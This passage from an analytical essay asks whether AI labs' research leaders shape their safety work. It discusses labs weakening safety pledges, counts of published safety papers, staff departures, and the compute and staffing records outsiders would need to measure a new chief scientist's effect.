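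Thousands of companies with different research directors cut back on science, so the directors' personal opinions are unlikely to be the cause. This is good evidence that market forces can outweigh any individual's influence, although directors may still have affected which companies cut the most. AI companies differ in that they spend more on research every year, but they also buy ideas from outside. For example, Alphabet's investment in Discovery Loop gives it a stake in work that Dean might once have done inside Google.

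AI companies have also loosened their safety policies in similar ways. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Their chief scientists had very different powers and opinions, so competition and government demand explain these changes better than any one chief scientist does. The companies may also have copied one another, in which case whoever changed policy first had more influence than the shared trend suggests.

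A lab's place in the index also depends on how other labs perform, so a rise under new research leaders can be misleading. Meta, which has new research leaders, rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI's fall from fourth to seventh would have moved Meta up one place on its own.

### Counts of safety research at AI labs

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Their report for the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, includes papers that were on a company's website or whose first author worked there. Better use of human feedback was the subject of 31 papers, interpretability of 19, making models reliable on unusual inputs of 10, and tests for dangerous abilities of 9. None was mainly about containing a model that might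 be working against its developer. The total depends on the counting method, and an earlier version left out relevant papers because of a programming error.

Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition of safety research that included reliability and problems with products already in use. They also added Microsoft and Meta, bringing the number of companies to five, and found 383 papers by these companies from January 2020 to March 2025. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'.

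Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has the newest figures by company. It lists 21 papers and blog posts for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta.

| Source | Period | Companies | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI | Papers on safe AI development | 80 |
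| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | The same three, Meta, Microsoft | Papers on safety and reliability | 383 |
| Arb Research | 2025 review | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta | Selected papers and blog posts | 54 |

These counts are not comparable enough to show a trend. The first averages about 31 papers a year. Arb Research lists 48 items for the same three companies, 55% more, but it includes blog posts and does not claim to be complete. Delaney and colleagues published their list of papers and their code, so other researchers could build a better series by applying the same rules to 2025 and 2026.

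Even a consistent series would leave out unpublished work, which may be substantial. A company may keep a safety method secret because publishing it would help attackers or improve a competitor's models. Arora and colleagues thought changes in publishing habits were unlikely to be the main reason for the decline they found, but the same cannot be assumed of AI labs. If a new chief scientist removed a review like the one Meta reportedly imposed on FAIR's papers, the number of papers could rise even if the lab did no more research than before.

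Figures on staff retention are harder to find, and no lab appears to publish them for its safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, and Meta announced about 600 job cuts, but neither figure gives a retention rate that can be compared across labs or years.

Team size is a poor measure of how many researchers a lab has lost. If 15 members of a 30-person safety team leave and the lab hires 20 others, the team grows by 17% but loses half of its original members. Researchers who leave one lab may also continue their work at another. Jan Leike continued his alignment research at Anthropic after he left OpenAI, so counting departures from OpenAI alone would exaggerate the damage to the field.

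### What a lab would have to release

OpenAI presumably already has many of the necessary records, because its leaders rank projects so regularly. To measure the effect of a new chief scientist, outsiders would need five kinds of information, starting at least two years before the change and continuing for three or four years after it:

- the compute that each project requested and received, month by month
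- the dates on which researchers joined, changed teams and left, without their names
- a list of completed studies, including unpublished ones and the reasons for withholding them
- the results of the same capability and safety tests on successive models
- the dates of major strategy decisions and of the first discussions about replacing the leader.

The last item would show whether the strategy changed before the company decided to change its leader. Independent researchers should also sort the projects into safety and capability work before they see how the compute changed, because many projects, such as training with human feedback, could go in either group. A lab that sorted its own projects afterwards could make its record look better by reclassifying a few large ones.

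One lab's records would still not be enough for a comparison between labs. If one of four similar labs changes its chief scientist and the change has no effect, there is still a one in four chance that this lab will have the largest fall in safety work. With 20 labs the chance would be one in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but there are not 20 comparable frontier labs.

Researchers could instead compare teams inside a lab, such as those that worked closely with the departing leader and those that did not. Central allocation of compute complicates this comparison, because giving one team more leaves less for the others. If a new chief scientist moves 10 units of compute from one 50-unit team to another, the teams end up with 40 and 60 units. The 20-unit gap between them is twice what either team gained or lost. Researchers would have to track the lab's whole budget to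 avoid counting the same transfer twice.

An unplanned absence would be a cleaner test of a chief scientist's influence than a resignation. Jenter and colleagues cite a study of Danish companies in which profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. An absence of a few months might be too short to affect a lab's discoveries, but researchers could check whether the lab allocated compute differently in the next round.

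Labs have good reasons not to publish all of this, since competitors could learn from a list of well-funded projects which methods look promising. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for a similar reason. A lab could reveal less by reporting each category's share of compute instead of the amounts, and by publishing two years later, when the details would be much less useful to competitors.
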